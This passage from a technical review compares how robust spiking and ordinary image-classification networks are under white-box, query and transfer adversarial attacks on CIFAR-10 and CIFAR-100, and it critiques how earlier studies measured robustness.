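Bu and colleagues included such a control when they tested whether leak makes a network more robust. Sharmin and colleagues had based that claim on the small VGG5. Bu and colleagues trained one quantised ordinary VGG-11 and six spiking versions on CIFAR-10, with λ from 0.5 to 1.0. They attacked all seven with white-box FGSM, using both STBP gradients and their own firing-rate method, RGA, on the spiking networks.

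With STBP, attacks succeeded slightly less often on the spiking networks than on the quantised network at some leak values, and slightly more often at others. With RGA, all six spiking networks were easier to fool than the quantised one. RGA's success rate also changed much less with leak than STBP's, so most of the apparent effect of leak came from the attacker's gradient. Bu and colleagues concluded that networks of LIF neurons are no more robust than ordinary ones.

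This test used only one attack step, and a one-step score is weak evidence of robustness for undefended networks. The ordinary VGG-11 that Özdenizci and Legenstein trained without a defence kept 20.35% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but 0.09% under 20 steps of PGD. A spiking VGG-11, also trained without a defence, kept 6.43% under an FGSM ensemble and 0% under a PGD ensemble. Neither network is robust, although their FGSM scores differ by 14 points.

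The higher success of RGA also doesn't prove that the spiking networks are weaker. Averaging a gradient over time makes it smoother, and a smoother gradient may be a better guide for one large step. Bu and colleagues tried two gradients on the spiking networks but only one kind of attack on the quantised network, and a smoothed gradient might have fooled that network more often too. The experiment is good evidence that leak doesn't make networks more robust, but only weak evidence that it makes them less so.

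### The same network before and after conversion

A converted spiking network starts with the ordinary network's weights, so the two make a natural pair for comparison. Özdenizci and Legenstein attacked six such pairs at 8/255. The ordinary networks had been trained on attacked images with standard adversarial training, TRADES, or MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Training surrogate" means that the attacker used only the surrogate from training, and "ensemble" means that the attacker used all 19 gradient methods. The last two columns show accuracy under the strongest attack reported for each type of network. That attack is AutoAttack for the ordinary networks and an APGD ensemble aimed at nine wrong classes in turn for the spiking ones.

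| Dataset and training | Clean, ordinary / spiking | PGD, ordinary | PGD, spiking, training surrogate | PGD, spiking, ensemble | Strongest, ordinary | Strongest, spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.55 / 92.14 | 21.15 | 37.42 | 13.18 | 16.64 | 9.19 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 92.10 / 91.39 | 32.94 | 62.03 | 19.65 | 27.62 | 16.11 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 92.68 / 91.47 | 27.54 | 49.90 | 17.79 | 21.98 | 13.09 |
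| CIFAR-100, standard | 74.90 / 70.02 | 9.46 | 12.56 | 7.64 | 7.05 | 5.41 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 73.87 / 67.84 | 10.74 | 12.97 | 7.79 | 8.43 | 5.50 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 72.61 / 67.10 | 14.72 | 14.27 | 8.90 | 11.04 | 6.43 |

When the attacker used only the training surrogate, the spiking network was more robust in five of the six pairs, by as much as 29 points. Against the ensemble attack, it was less robust in all six, by 8 to 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 6 on CIFAR-100. Özdenizci and Legenstein suspect that earlier claims that spiking networks are more robust arose similarly, from shallow networks and attacks with a single surrogate.

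They warn that the ensemble is "not necessarily equivalent" to PGD on an ordinary network, although they consider it the better basis for comparison. The ensemble makes 19 attempts at each image and ordinary PGD makes one, which puts the spiking network at a disadvantage, but each of the 19 follows an inexact gradient, which makes the attack weaker. The last two columns avoid part of this problem because AutoAttack also makes several attempts, and the spiking network did worse in every pair there too. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 7 to 12 points.

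The pairs don't match perfectly. The ordinary networks were trained on ten-step attacks, while the spiking networks were then fine-tuned on one-step attacks, which may have removed some of the robustness they inherited. The spiking networks were also 5 to 6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images. The loss of robustness was greatest where the two kinds of training differed most. An ordinary VGG-11 trained at 8/255 kept 53.38% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the best spiking network converted from it, fine-tuned at only 2/255, kept 26.90% under the ensemble. The study included no quantised network, so it cannot separate the effect of spikes from the effects of rounding and fine-tuning. It claims only that it observed no white-box benefit of spiking networks.

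One of the best spiking results on CIFAR-10 also falls short of that ordinary VGG-11. The pruned VGG-16 that Schmolli and colleagues converted after training at 8/255 had 83.2% clean accuracy and 40.0% accuracy under a ten-step PGD ensemble. The ordinary VGG-11 had 85.07% clean accuracy and 53.57% under ten-step PGD. The architectures differ, and the pruned network had lost 90% of its connections, but Schmolli and colleagues also used extra training images to make their ordinary networks more robust before conversion.

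### Attacks that need no surrogate

Attacks that only query a network work the same way on spiking and ordinary networks. Square Attack changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the network's output closer to an error. Özdenizci and Legenstein allowed it 5,000 queries per image at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the converted VGG-11 with standard training kept 50.2% accuracy, SNN-RAT 46.3%, and the ordinary network that the VGG-11 was converted from 32.99%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 18.8%, 17.5% and 15.53%, in the same order. The ordinary network fell behind the spiking ones after about 1,000 queries.

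Under the same Square Attack, the spiking network kept 50.2% accuracy and the ordinary network kept 32.99%. This 17-point lead is some of the strongest evidence in favour of spiking networks, but it measures how well random search works on each network, and white-box attacks on the same two networks show that random search works much worse on the spiking one. AutoAttack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 16.64%, so about half of the images that survived Square Attack had adversarial examples within the budget. The strongest white-box ensemble lowered the spiking network's accuracy to 9.19%, so at least four fifths of its surviving images had adversarial examples that random search had missed.

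A likely reason is that a spiking network's output changes in jumps. A patch can push many neurons towards their thresholds without making any of them fire. The output then stays the same, and the search discards a useful step. A quantised network's output also changes in jumps, so running Square Attack on one would show whether the obstacle comes from spikes or just from rounding.

An attacker can also avoid surrogate gradients by computing exact gradients on an ordinary network and showing the resulting images to the spiking one. Özdenizci and Legenstein did this with 20-step PGD and the ordinary network from each pair. They also made images on a second spiking network, converted in the same way but fine-tuned from a different random seed. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the spiking networks with standard training under these attacks at 8/255.

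| Dataset | Square Attack, 5,000 queries | Images from the ordinary source | Images from the second spiking network | White-box PGD ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.2 | 29.81 | 42.27 | 13.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8 | 25.52 | 11.88 | 7.64 |

On both datasets, one of the two transfer attacks did more damage than the query attack did with 5,000 queries. Resistance to queries is therefore a real obstacle for an attacker who has only the network's outputs, but a smaller one for an attacker who can obtain or train a similar network. The stronger transfer images came from the ordinary source network on CIFAR-10 and from the second spiking network on CIFAR-100. Özdenizci and Legenstein believe this difference is related to the lower weight they gave attacked images when fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which perhaps left the spiking network closer to its source.

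### Why low transfer is not robustness

Other pairs of networks share far fewer adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues measured transfer on CIFAR-10 among six spiking networks, three convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to relate them. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly, used one network to make adversarial versions at a budget of 0.031, and counted how many fooled the other. They did this with FGSM, PGD, a momentum version of PGD, and APGD, and recorded the highest of the four success rates.

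The next table shows some of their success rates, in per cent. Each row is the network they used to make the images, and each column is the network they tried to fool. Where the two are the same, the figure is the white-box success rate.

| Images made on | Spiking SEW ResNet-18 | Spiking VGG-16, direct | Spiking VGG-16, converted | Ordinary VGG-16 | Transformer ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
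| Spiking SEW ResNet-18 | 92.0 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 4.8 |
| Spiking VGG-16, direct | 15.3 | 89.9 | 46.6 | 44.0 | 6.5 |
| Spiking VGG-16, converted | 13.6 | 42.4 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 14.4 | 65.4 | 98.6 | 83.9 | 10.9 |
| Transformer ViT-L-16 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 9.9 | 99.0 |

A white-box attack fooled the SEW ResNet-18 on 92.0% of images, but images transferred from any of the other 11 networks fooled it at most 15.3% of the time. An evaluator who tested only transferred images would have wrongly called it highly robust. Similarly, a white-box attack fooled the transformer on 99.0% of images, while images transferred from spiking networks fooled it at most 6.5% of the time.

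To see why both can be true, suppose the attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that the source network's gradient indicates. If g is the target network's gradient, and the two gradients agree in sign on a share p of the pixels, regardless of the size of the entries, the target's loss rises by about

(2p − 1)·ε·Σ|g_i|

A white-box attack on a network with exact gradients has p = 1. With p = 0.55, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.1, so a transferred perturbation of 8/255 raises the loss only as much as a white-box perturbation of 0.8/255. The target's gradient g, and so its vulnerability, is the same in both cases. Transfer therefore measures how similar two networks are, and two equally vulnerable networks will score differently if one resembles the source more. This weakens the black-box comparisons of 2019 and 2020, which used adversarial images made on ordinary networks or on ordinary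 copies of spiking ones.

Transfer can also be low between two ordinary networks or between two spiking ones. Adversarial images from a large convolutional network called BiT fooled the ordinary VGG-16 6.1% of the time, and those from the spiking SEW ResNet-18 fooled the directly trained spiking VGG-16 19.3% of the time. The converted VGG-16 sends spikes through every layer, yet it shares its weights and most of its adversarial examples with the ordinary VGG-16. Xu and colleagues' statement that transfer between convolutional networks and directly trained spiking networks is low describes the SEW ResNet-18 much better than the spiking VGG-16, which was fooled by 65.4% of the images from its ordinary counterpart.

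The pairs in the study are not well matched. Clean accuracy ranged from 81.1% for the SEW ResNet-18 to 99.1% for the transformer in the table, and BiT was pretrained on a much larger image set. Some of the white-box figures are also questionable. The 83.9% attack success rate on the ordinary VGG-16 is low for an undefended network, and adversarial images made on that network fooled the converted one more often than they fooled the network itself.

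Low transfer could still help a defender who runs a spiking network and a transformer together, but not against attacks like MDSE that combine the gradients of both.

### No comparison yet under the strongest attacks

A brief search in October 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that attacks matched spiking and ordinary networks with ASSG or an equally strong method. The main evaluation of ASSG covered only spiking networks. In February 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues described the robustness of spiking networks as "significantly constrained", but they compared their defence, TGO, with other defences for spiking networks.

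Until someone attacks matched pairs in this way, only rough comparisons across studies are possible. The most robust of the four adversarially trained spiking networks had 77.93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23.00% accuracy under 100 iterations of ASSG at 8/255. The ordinary VGG-11 that Özdenizci and Legenstein trained at 4/255 did better on both measures, with 91.05% clean accuracy and 32.61% under AutoAttack. The networks differ in architecture and training, and either could account for the gap. Xu and colleagues also found that spiking networks given friendly adversarial training were less robust than convolutional networks in published results. They suggest that a method designed for ordinary networks may not be fully adapted to spiking ones.
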